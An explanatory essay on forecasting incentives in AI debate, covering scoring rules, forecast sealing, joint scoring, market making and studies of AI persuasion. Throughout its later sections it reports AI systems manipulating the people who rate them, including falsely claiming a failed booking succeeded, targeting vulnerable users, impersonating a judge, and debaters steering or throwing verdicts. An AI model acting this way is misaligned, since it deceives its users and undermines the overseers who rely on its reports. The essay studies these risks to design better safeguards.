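For the Brier score and a yes-or-no question, Oesterheld and colleagues' bound limits the error of the best-scoring forecast, p − q, to the steepest slope of the response function times the forecast's distance from 0.5. That distance is never more than 0.5, so the error is at most half the steepest slope. On the drifting octopus panel, the bound is 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105, which is exactly the error found above. If the steepest slope is below 1, there is only one fixed point, and the forecast's distance from it is at most the bound divided by 1 minus that slope. Here that limit is 0.105/0.7 = 0.15, which is exactly the forecast's distance from the fixed point.

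Their simulations of yes-or-no questions show that some forecasts are as bad as the bound allows when the slope is 0.5 or less. The errors shrink at higher slopes, but this is not reassuring, because they shrink when the forecast itself moves the judges closer to it. If the octopus judges moved 90% of the way towards the forecast, the debater would do best to announce 1.0, and q would be 0.97, an error of only three percentage points.

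They also generated 1,000 random response functions for questions with five possible outcomes, and dropped 52 that took too long to solve. They measured error as the straight-line distance between the five announced probabilities and the five true ones. The average error was 0.10, and a quarter of the errors were above 0.138. The error depended more on where the fixed point lay than on how strongly the forecast influenced the outcome. They conclude that errors of more than 5 to 10% are common in this setting. But they drew the response functions at random, not from observations of people, so the simulations show that large errors don't require a contrived response, but are weak evidence about any particular panel.

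### A rule that works for two outcomes

For yes-or-no questions, the problem has a theoretical remedy. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the designer knows a limit on the slope of the response function, then for any chosen tolerance, some proper scoring rule keeps the error of the best-scoring forecast below it.

The rule works by changing the shape of the expected-score curve, which shows what an honest forecaster earns at each q. A steep curve gives the debater more reason to move q, and a sharply bending curve increases the penalty for inaccuracy. The error of the best-scoring forecast is the slope of the response function times the curve's steepness divided by its bend. For the exponential curve e^(kq), steepness divided by bend is 1/k everywhere, so the designer can make the error as small as desired by choosing a large k. With k = 30 on the drifting panel, the debater announces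 about 0.714 when the true chance is 0.704, an error of one percentage point instead of ten.

The drawback is that the stakes vary greatly with the true chance. With k = 30, a given misreport lowers the expected score about 400 times as much when the true chance is 0.7 as when it is 0.5. A system trained on this rule might predict evenly divided panels very badly, since errors there would barely lower its score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that achieves such accuracy has similarly uneven stakes, and that the imbalance grows exponentially as the tolerance shrinks.

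Under the exponential rule, a debater also scores higher for a yes than for a no at every q. If there are several fixed points, the debater chooses the highest, or the lowest if the designer reverses the curve. That could be useful in the bank example, since everyone prefers the calm outcome. On the octopus motion, the designer would be taking sides and adding to what the debater can gain by arguing for that side.

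The remedy fails when there are three or more possible outcomes, as when judges can vote "undecided" or one forecast covers two motions together. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some error is then unavoidable under every proper scoring rule, and that it grows at least in proportion to the forecast's influence when that influence is small.

The likely reason is geometric. With three outcomes, the possible forecasts fill a triangle, and the expected score is the height of a surface above it. The error stays small however the judges respond only if the surface bends sharply in every direction, relative to its steepness. Along a contour line, where the height stays the same, the surface bends sharply only if the contour itself curves tightly. Every contour would therefore have to be a tiny loop, but the contours of a single bowl can't all be tiny and still cover the whole triangle. On a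 yes-or-no question, the problem doesn't arise because the forecast can only go up or down.

### Training for stability

Another approach is to keep the Brier score but train for the performatively stable forecast instead of the performatively optimal one. On the drifting octopus panel, 0.7 is stable because no other forecast would score better on the verdicts that 0.7 produces. The optimal forecast is 0.85, which scores best when each forecast is scored on the verdicts it produces. Under any strictly proper rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points.

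A designer can reach a stable forecast by repeated retraining. In each round, the designer publishes a forecast, collects the verdicts, and fits the next forecast to them as though they were fixed. The octopus forecasts run 0.85, 0.745, 0.714, 0.704 and so on towards 0.7, because each round removes 70% of the remaining gap. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review a theorem that guarantees convergence when the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss function is suitably curved. For this panel, a slope between −1 and 1 is enough.

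If the designer shows each forecast to the judges and reinforces the forecasts that score well, the debater also gets credit for changing q, so training favours 0.85 over the stable forecast. Since debate training works by reward, a designer who wants the stable forecast has to arrange for it deliberately, for example by training the forecasting part separately on verdicts already collected. Oesterheld and colleagues list other procedures that lead to fixed points or close to them, including prediction markets in which each trader is too small to move the outcome much.

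None of these procedures selects a good fixed point. In the bank example, all three fixed points are stable, but retraining moves away from 0.6. It ends at 0.9 if the first forecast is slightly above 0.6 and at 0.1 if it is slightly below, so what happens to the bank depends on the first forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues see an advantage in this, since the AI at least isn't choosing the fixed point to serve some goal.

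Perdomo objects to stability for a different reason. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated, and therefore stable, and still have the largest expected loss that an honest forecast can have. A panel might stay evenly split if the forecast is 0.5 and become unanimous if it is 1.0. Either forecast would come true, but the first would have an expected loss of 0.25 and explain none of the variation in the votes. This is a fair criticism of a medical or economic forecast. On the octopus motion, though, the judges may be split because the question is hard, and a debater that leaves them split has done its job better than one that makes them unanimous.

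### Sealing the forecast

The simplest remedy is to seal the forecast until the last judge has voted, which makes the response function flat. If a sound argument has brought the panel to 0.7, a debater who forecasts 0.85 instead of 0.7 then lowers its expected score from 0.79 to 0.7675. This method works for any number of outcomes, and it doesn't require exponential stakes or a limit on how suggestible the judges are.

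The seal has to cover more than the number, because a debater can also reveal its forecast in its argument. If it tells the panel "nearly everyone who thinks this over ends up agreeing", a judge who wants to be on the winning side can respond as they would to a poll. Judges who vote at different times also mustn't hear the forecasts of one another's votes. Later panels may have read the published results, so a designer who runs many debates on the same motion would need to withhold the forecasts for longer or choose judges who haven't followed the earlier rounds.

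Sealing the forecast also has a drawback, because a forecast is most useful before the verdict. Someone who has to decide this week whether to license an octopus farm might want to know how a careful panel would vote. The designer can show that person the forecast early, as long as the judges don't see it. If the judges themselves need the forecast, sealing would keep it from them until it was too late to use, so the designer has to fall back on stable training or a lopsided scoring rule.

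Even a perfect seal affects only the number, and the debater can still steer the panel with its arguments.

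## Can AI debaters move and predict human verdicts, and would training teach them to combine the two?

In the earlier tables, the debater moved its panel by whatever amount the arithmetic required. Several recent experiments have measured how much AI systems can actually change people's views.

### How far AI can move people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments on 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 15 minutes with a partner trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. The software chose the partner at random and didn't reveal whether it was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic, and the researchers counted only the change in ratings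 beyond that group's.

The strongest human opponents were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but the AI still moved people 4.6 points further than they did.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
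|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool showed the debaters how far each of their conversations had moved people and what the AI would have written in their place, but it didn't significantly improve their results. When the researchers slowed the AI to the debaters' own pace, about 50 words per message and a minute and a half per reply, it no longer did better than the coached debaters.

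Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage comes from how much information it delivers. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when restricted. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods, since the share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the partner had made things up. A debate designer can easily impose a word limit, and these results suggest that it would reduce steering, though only to the level of a well-coached champion.

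Points on an agreement scale don't convert directly into votes, but 48% of the people who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI. Suppose the 40% of the octopus panel who would vote no switch at the same rate, and nobody switches from yes to no. Then q rises from 0.6 to about 0.79, and an honest forecaster's expected score rises from 0.76 to about 0.84. That gain is more than seven times the 0.01 a debater gets for correctly forecasting 0.6 instead of guessing 0.5. This probably overestimates the effect of persuasion, because some people change their answers whoever they talk to, and a panel at a debate also hears the other side.

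*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that AI matches or beats human persuaders in some studies and falls short in others, and finds that context explains much of the variation. So a figure for British policy proposals may not apply to a moral motion.

### Whether the effect lasts until the vote

Only persuasion that lasts until the vote, a week after the debate, affects the debater's score. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, most of them about ten months after the conversation. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. The researchers had preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up. If the octopus panel kept a similar share of its shift, about a seventh, q would end up near 0.63, and steering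 would gain the debater about 0.006, less than it gains by reading the panel correctly.

A designer who could wait ten months for the verdict would therefore remove most of the reward for steering. Waiting only a week may not do the same, and the closest evidence on that comes from an experiment on moral judgments.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. Each participant then discussed some of the cases with a neutral chatbot and others with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating. The second chatbot argued for leniency if the participant had rated the act above 5, and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from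 7.5 to 7.0 straight afterwards and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, which happened with only 26 participants, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Participants rated the two chatbots about equally convincing, which the researchers take as a sign that people hadn't noticed the attempt to influence them.

The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. This is a weakness in the design, because people who give an extreme rating tend to give a milder one when asked again, so their ratings might have shifted anyway. The neutral conversations do little to rule this out, since high and low ratings could both move towards the middle and leave the average unchanged. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses do rule it out, but the sample was small, young and recruited through one university. The shifts were also too small to change many votes,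 except among judges who were already close to the middle, though there may be quite a few of those on a contested motion.

It would be unwise to count on a week's delay to undo the debater's influence, because moral persuasion by chatbots seems to last at least two weeks. Neither experiment measured what happens between two weeks and five months.

### What an opponent changes

The persuaders in both experiments had the participant to themselves. In a debate, someone argues back.

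Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. A judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each, and chose again. The share of correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one statement, which was true half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change easily explained by chance. The study's 507 human judgments are spread over five experiments, so each comparison uses only a fraction of them.

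The 16-point rise somewhat overstates the benefit of debate. The judges who read debates started below the 50% expected from guessing, so anything that unsettled them enough to guess again would have raised their accuracy. The difference between the final figures, 57.6% and 48.8%, is a more cautious estimate of what the opponent contributed. Panels of human judges with weighted votes did even better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Results were mixed when weaker AI models were the judges, so a designer can't assume that an inexpensive AI panel would benefit from debate as people do.

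Judges on the octopus motion will often arrive with strong opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 judges with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 whether claims about the disease were true. Debate between two copies of GPT-4o raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser that was right half the time, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

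That small average change combines large shifts toward the truth and away from it. When a lone adviser argued for a false answer to judges who had started with the true one, only 49.3% of them still gave the true answer afterwards. Advisers were more persuasive when they were right, and 74.7% of judges who had started with a false answer then switched to the true one.

Debate made judges less likely to change their answers than talking to a single adviser did. Judges with mainstream views changed their answers in 24% of debates, compared with 38% of adviser sessions. Sceptics changed theirs in 28% of debates and 35% of adviser sessions, a difference that could be due to chance. Judges with mainstream views went from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of adviser sessions.

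On the octopus motion, which has no answer key, the researchers could only have counted how many judges moved. The protection also depends on an opponent who wants to win. The earlier example with a double-weighted forecast reward showed that a debater on the less popular side can score best by deliberately losing. Judges who hear a half-hearted opponent are in much the same position as Rahman and colleagues' judges, who had a single adviser.

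### How well debaters predict their judges

Language models seem to be poor at predicting whether they will win a debate. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) staged 60 debates on policy motions between ten models. After each of its three speeches, a model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory. Only one side can win, so accurate bets must average 50 across both sides. The models' bets averaged 72.9 after the opening speeches and 83.3 after the closing ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished at 75 or higher.

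Models debating copies of themselves were also overconfident, with bets rising from 64.1 to 75.2. Even when Prasad and Nguyen told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average bet rose to 57.1 by the end. The most effective remedy they tried was a prompt asking each model to consider why its opponent could win, which cut the rise over the debate to about three points.

This overconfidence lowers a debater's expected Brier score. A debater that always says 83% and wins half of its debates has an expected score of 0.64, while one that always says 50% gets 0.75. The first debater could gain 0.11 just by learning to say 50%.

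Overconfidence also gives a debater a reason to steer the verdict. If it holds its forecast of winning fixed at p, any increase in its actual chance of winning raises its expected score by 2p − 1 times that increase. At p = 0.83 this factor is 0.66, so the debater has about two-thirds as much reason to persuade as one rewarded only for winning.

The experiment can't show how well the debaters would predict a human panel, because the verdicts came from a jury of AI models. These jurors often disagreed with one another and sometimes reversed themselves on an identical debate. The debaters also had nothing at stake in their bets, and nobody trained them to bet well. All ten debaters were released by 2025, and newer models may be better at judging their chances.

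A debater can use information about its judges to predict their verdicts. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, used 145 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. They first established which answer each of four models gave consistently. They then described a judge whose character suggested the opposite view, and asked the model which side it would like to defend. For example, a model that had put duty above retribution might face a vindictive judge. The models frequently switched to the side the judge seemed likely to favour, but rarely switched when they had no description of the judge.

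So models will use what they know about a judge to choose a position, even without training on forecasts. They weren't especially good at winning this way, because all four were more persuasive when they defended their initial view. However, another AI model rated their arguments for the opposite view as clearer and more relevant. The judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the researchers had told to be objective and not to play the character they had described.

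A forecaster could use two of that judge's habits. It picked the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating, so its verdict depended more on the question than on the debaters. It also favoured the second speaker when the debaters took turns. A debater that noticed this could predict verdicts more accurately by raising its forecast for the second speaker, even though speaking order has nothing to do with the motion.

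Human moral judgments are also fairly predictable on average. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes an earlier comparison in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's ratings, but disputes that this makes such models stand-ins for people. The correlation is also limited evidence of forecasting skill, because a model can achieve a high correlation over hundreds of scenarios by telling terrible acts from trivial ones. The octopus debater has to tell a 60% chance from a 70% chance on a single question that divides people.

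It also has to predict what a debate will do to that chance. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) cites work in which models forecast how much experimental treatments change people's responses on average. But when it compared five models with people judging whistleblowers, the models broadly matched people's judgments of the whistleblowers' character while seeing more goodwill and less hostility in their motives than people did. A debater with the same bias might predict well how a panel would judge without a debate, but misjudge the effect of a speech about octopus farmers' motives.

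### Would training teach a debater to steer?

Even if a debater could raise its score by steering the verdict, training wouldn't necessarily teach it to do so. Developers usually train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters in the direction that would have reduced its error. If developers treat the verdict as fixed when calculating these adjustments, as in the retraining described earlier, no adjustment reinforces a forecast for having changed the verdict.

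*Joint Scoring Rules* lists four ways in which a predictor could come to exploit its influence anyway:

1. The model carries out a search, by design or because it learned to. It compares several possible predictions and picks the one with the best expected score, which includes any effect on the outcome.
2. Some selection pressure other than gradient descent acts on the model, such as competition between companies.
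3. The model learns from historical data that it can't influence, and then generalises in an unintended way when it makes predictions that it knows will have an effect.
4. Developers find a way of building powerful models that doesn't rely on gradient-based updates, so the reassurance from gradient descent no longer applies.

These routes matter most for an octopus debater if the designer trains the forecast separately and never rewards the speeches for the forecast score. If the designer instead uses reinforcement learning and credits the score to everything the debater wrote, training can teach it to steer directly. Suppose one kind of speech leaves the panel at 0.6 and another brings it to 0.7, and the debater forecasts honestly both times. The expected scores are 0.76 and 0.79, so training makes the second kind of speech more common, whether or not the debater knows why it scores better.

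The difference of 0.03 is hard to detect, though, because a single judge's vote changes the score by 0.2 or 0.4 in this example. The designer would need about 200 votes on each kind of speech before the difference reached twice its standard error. With human judges who take a week to vote, that would be slow and expensive, so a designer would be tempted to train against simulated judges.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied the second pathway before language models were good debaters. Their motivating example is a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by learning what its users like, or by changing its users or driving some away until those who remain are easier to predict. The paper calls an incentive hidden if the learner doesn't respond to it, and points out that changing the training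 method can reveal the incentive even if the scoring stays the same.

One test of this used a very simple prediction task. The system has to guess two random numbers, and its best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict, so a wrong answer now makes later answers better. Ordinary gradient descent passed the test. It did not learn to exploit this effect, because each step only reduced the current error.

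The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, and many systems failed the test. This method trains several copies of a system side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. It compares the copies by their performance at the end of a stretch of training, so a copy that made its own task easier along the way looks like a better predictor. In a simulated news service, the same method made users' interests drift sooner, faster and further. A developer who trains several octopus debaters and keeps the one with the best forecasting record is doing something similar by hand.

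Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy they call context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner makes its copy more predictable, the next learner to use that copy gets the benefit. Context swapping worked in the simple tests but not in the simulated news service.

They wanted to remove the reward for changing people rather than reward a system for keeping people as they are. They argue that removing the reward is often better, since good arguments and evidence ought to change what people prefer.

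Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that a language model can quickly learn to influence the people who score it. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model that behaved well in nearly all of their scenarios, and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging drug use when a user wanted encouragement and claiming to have booked tickets after the booking had failed.

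One of their scenarios is close to steering. A user is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as starting to smoke, and asks for advice. In the simulation, users who go ahead have a pleasant experience and then tend to rate the chatbot's later messages more highly. Without being told to, the chatbot learned to raise those later ratings by leaving out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic. Real users' ratings may not follow the rules the researchers wrote for simulated users.

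In the therapy scenario, only 2% of users were easy to manipulate, and the model received hints about each user's personality. It learned to recognise those users and mistreat them, while behaving properly with almost everyone else. A debater that made a separate forecast for each judge might likewise learn which judges are worth trying to manipulate, and an inspector who read a random sample of its speeches could easily miss this.

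The obvious safeguards didn't work reliably. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data improved the model's results on safety tests but didn't reduce the harmful behaviour much. Filtering out bad conversations with another language model worked somewhat better, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

More recent studies have trained the debaters themselves, and Carro and colleagues' 2026 paper reviews two of them. In one, by Wells and co-authors, reinforcement learning with a weak AI judge raised accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's errors. In the other, Kenton and co-authors found less exploitation of the reward after debate training than after training on ordinary AI feedback. A human panel will have weaknesses too, though different ones from an AI judge's.

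None of these experiments rewards one system both for persuading people and for forecasting their decisions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) comes closest. It trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations about 707 political issues to predict, at each turn, how far the person's belief would change. It then used this predictor as a reward model, scoring chatbots' replies to make the chatbots more persuasive. Combined with training on the most successful earlier dialogues, this kind of optimisation could make them substantially more persuasive. A debater rewarded for its forecasts would instead use persuasion to make those forecasts more accurate. Both tasks require a model of how a person will respond to an argument, and a system that has one can use it for either purpose.

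A debater trained on both rewards would therefore probably learn to steer, at least if the training credited its speeches with the forecast score. But it would probably become a better forecaster first. An overconfident debater that forecasts 0.83 for a panel at 0.6 can gain 0.05 by changing one number, and that error is easier to see in the votes than the merits of one speech over another. Writing speeches that unite a panel is harder to learn. A developer who checked the debater early in training might therefore see it forecast more honestly and conclude that the reward was working as intended. To test whether the debater later learned to steer, an experimenter could give some judges its speeches from after training and others its speeches from before, and see which group was closer to unanimous.

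## Does setting one AI against another remove the incentive?

In the COVID-19 experiment, most judges changed their answers less often after a debate than after talking to a single adviser. An opponent can therefore limit how far a debater moves the panel. Whether the debater still gains by trying to move it depends on what the designer rewards each debater for. The opponent might argue back, compete to give the better forecast, or do all the persuading while the other debater only forecasts.

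### An opponent who argues back

In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment measured the effect of adding an opponent, without training any models. It used best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n answers and the experimenter keeps the one the judge rates highest. Raising n makes the selected answers more convincing to that judge, much as training would. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker model served as the judge and estimated the probability that the solution was correct.

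On programming problems, selecting solutions against the judge alone raised their win rate but lowered their accuracy. When the judge also read a critique, the win rate fell and accuracy rose. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, however, selecting against the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, even without a critique. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy on the programming problems and the puzzles but reduced it on formal mathematical proofs.

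Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made no clear difference to the judge's accuracy. This suggests the judge benefited from having a critique at all, rather than from the critic's effort to win. But with only 28 questions, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained the debaters themselves at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. One model learned two roles, solving competition-style mathematics problems and criticising the solutions. A weaker model read each exchange and voted eight times on whether the answer was right. The solver's reward was r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − r.

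When the solver trained without a critic, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It had learned to fool the judge, for example by adding remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions did this. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The two-point gain is small, but accuracy with a critic also stayed near its peak. That stability matters more to a designer who has no answer key and can't tell when to stop training.

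The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They think debate training will lead to this kind of exploitation unless the rules restrict the players. The limit may also have kept the critic from explaining subtle errors.

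Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that the critic still used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge rule against the solver. They would accept even a lying critic, because they discard the critic after training and keep only the solver's first answer. A lying critic would be a problem on the octopus panel, because the designer wants to know what the judges conclude and the lies change that conclusion.

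A critic doesn't always help. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of debater and judge on programming and logic problems, and the critic improved the judge's decisions in three. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. The judge then endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In the other two pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic.

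All of these experiments used questions with answer keys. Without one, Arcadia Alignment would have seen the win rate rise on the programming problems but could not have known that accuracy was falling. The octopus judges have no answer key either, and they can't check a critic's moral claims by running a program on a counterexample.

The critics in the DeepMind experiment had a reason to oppose the solver, because they gained every vote it lost. Rewarding debaters for accurate forecasts creates no such conflict. If the octopus panel moves from a 0.6 probability of yes to a certain yes, both debaters' expected forecast scores rise from 0.76 to 1.

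### Scoring the forecasts against each other

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Rubi Hudson proposes paying each forecaster the difference between its own score and the average score of the others. With two forecasters and the Brier score, the expected payment to the forecaster that says p₁, when the other says p₂, is

expected margin = (p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)²

The loss from uncertainty, q(1 − q), is the same for both forecasters, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If both are accurate, each gets zero whether the panel is divided or unanimous. A forecaster that made the panel easier to predict would help its rival by the same amount.

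Hudson's main theorem concerns a decision-maker who asks several forecasters what would happen under each option, and then chooses. In the earlier example, an adviser gained by saying that an option with a 50% chance of success had a 20% chance, so that the decision-maker chose one with a 25% chance instead. Suppose a second adviser gives honest forecasts, and the decision-maker judges each option by its most favourable forecast. The decision-maker then chooses the 50% option, and under the logarithmic score the honest adviser beats the liar by about 0.22 on average. If both advisers lie, both get zero, and either could gain 0.22 by telling the truth.

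Overselling a poor option fails for a similar reason. If one adviser's exaggeration gets the option chosen, another adviser can give an honest forecast for that option without changing the choice, and will score better than the exaggerator.

The theorem shows that with two or more forecasters, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster can gain by changing its report alone. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the option it would prefer if it knew the true probabilities. Hudson proves that among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this form can achieve this, so a designer is unlikely to arrive at one by accident. However, the forecasters have little reason to be careful about options nobody will choose, since those forecasts are never scored.

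The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Hudson's experiments relax this assumption a little. They used a simulated world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation, and a randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. The training deliberately let forecasters profit from influencing the decision-maker.

Without the joint score, the forecasters became very accurate about whichever action the decision-maker chose, because they steered the choice towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With the joint score, both kept rising, whether the forecaster competed against an exact copy of itself or against a slightly different forecast, which Hudson produced by randomly switching off parts of the same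 network.

Another experiment started with forecasters that had already learned to manipulate the decision-maker. Making them compete against the slightly different forecast reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the reward for it. So small disagreements between forecasters don't seem to ruin the method. But these forecasters could influence the outcome only through their forecasts, whereas debaters can also argue.

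### What happens when the forecasters can argue

Suppose the debater on the yes side of the octopus motion has sealed a forecast of 0.7, and the debater on the no side a forecast of 0.4. (The figures for this panel are again arithmetic from the formula, and none of them comes from Hudson.) If a judge votes yes, the yes debater's margin is 0.27. If the judge votes no, it is −0.33. On average,

yes debater's expected margin = 0.27q − 0.33(1 − q) = 0.6q − 0.33

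The no debater's margin is the yes debater's margin with the opposite sign, so once the forecasts are fixed, one debater gains whenever q rises and the other whenever q falls. With its forecast sealed at 0.7, the yes debater gains one and a half times as much from any push towards yes as it would if it were paid only on its own Brier score.

The joint score does at least make the debaters work against each other, as a reward for winning would, and neither can gain by giving up. If the debater arguing no let the panel become unanimous for yes, it would lose 0.27. The joint score therefore removes the incentive to lose on purpose, which arose when the designer added an ordinary forecast score to the reward for winning.

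The bigger difficulty is that a debater may privately know how persuasive it can be. Suppose both debaters would forecast 0.6, but one has an anecdote that will move the panel to 0.8. It forecasts 0.8, tells the anecdote and wins by (0.6 − 0.8)² = 0.04. It would have earned the same by discovering that the panel already stood at 0.8, so the joint score rewards a secret plan to persuade the judges as much as better information about them. Hudson's theorem avoids this case by assuming that everyone knows the true probabilities. Here, that would require each debater to know what the other is about to say and how well it will work.

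The table compares what a debater gains by shifting the panel under the ordinary Brier score and under the joint score. In each case the debater forecasts the new q correctly.

| Shift in q | Brier score alone | Joint score, rival doesn't foresee the shift | Joint score, rival foresees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0 |
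| 0.9 to 0.6 | −0.15 | 0.09 | 0 |

The last row is encouraging. A debater can now gain by raising a sound objection to a confident panel's view, because the reward is for surprising the rival rather than for removing doubt. But a misleading anecdote can surprise the rival just as well.

A designer can reduce the gain from private plans by collecting the forecasts after the last speech. By then both debaters have heard the anecdote, and if the rival judges its effect correctly, both forecast 0.8 and neither gains. A debater can still gain from persuasion whose effect the rival misjudges, perhaps because the rival fails to appreciate a subtle argument or recognise a manipulative technique. Such misjudgements may be common, since language models have been poor at predicting whether they will win their own debates.

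### Separating the forecaster from the persuader

A designer could also stop the forecaster from arguing at all. Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposes training two models, a predictor and an adversary. For a yes-or-no question, the training goes like this:

1. The predictor states the probability that a human will answer yes at the end of the procedure.
2. The adversary reads the prediction and writes an argument meant to change it as much as possible.
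3. The predictor reads the argument and makes a new prediction.
4. The two models repeat this until the predictions stop changing or they reach a set number of rounds.
5. The human reads all the arguments and gives a final probability.
6. The designer rewards the predictor for how close each prediction came to the human's final view, and the adversary for how far each argument moved the prediction.
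7. After training, the designer discards the adversary and keeps the predictor.

On the octopus motion, the predictor might start at 0.6. The adversary presents evidence about how octopuses respond to confinement, and the prediction rises to 0.8. The adversary then points out a weakness in that evidence, and the prediction falls to 0.7. If no further argument from the adversary makes a difference, the human reads the exchange and ends up at about 0.7. After enough training, the predictor should predict 0.7 before anyone has argued.

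Market making takes its name from a comparison with betting markets. Suppose a share that pays $1 if an event happens costs $0.60, and a trader can raise the event's probability to 0.9. The trader can profit by buying shares at $0.60 and then raising their average value to $0.90. If the price is stable even though such traders exist, it must already account for everything they could do. In market making, the adversary is the trader, and it manipulates the outcome with its arguments. At the intended equilibrium, the prediction is what the human would believe after hearing every argument that could change their mind. Hubinger thinks this is a better goal than that of ordinary debate, since two debaters present only the best cases for two positions.

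The predictor makes no speeches, but it can still influence the human indirectly. The adversary reads each prediction and chooses an argument against it, so a different prediction might lead the human to hear different arguments. Hubinger therefore wants both models to be myopic, meaning that each considers only the reward for its current step. A myopic predictor wouldn't choose a prediction for its effect on later arguments. An adversary that planned ahead could also cheat by releasing its evidence in small pieces and collecting a reward for each.

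### Would the predictions settle on the truth?

Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote the DeepMind paper on debate training, raised several objections in a discussion of the proposal. One was that market making requires more of the human, who has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments, while a debate judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better.

Shah's example is adding up a long list of numbers, where each argument can mention only two numbers and their sum. In a debate, one side claims a total for each half of the list, and the other side picks the half whose total it thinks is wrong. They keep halving until the judge can check a single addition, which takes about ten rounds for 1,000 numbers. In market making, the human has no reason to trust a claim about half the list, so the adversary needs roughly 1,000 arguments.

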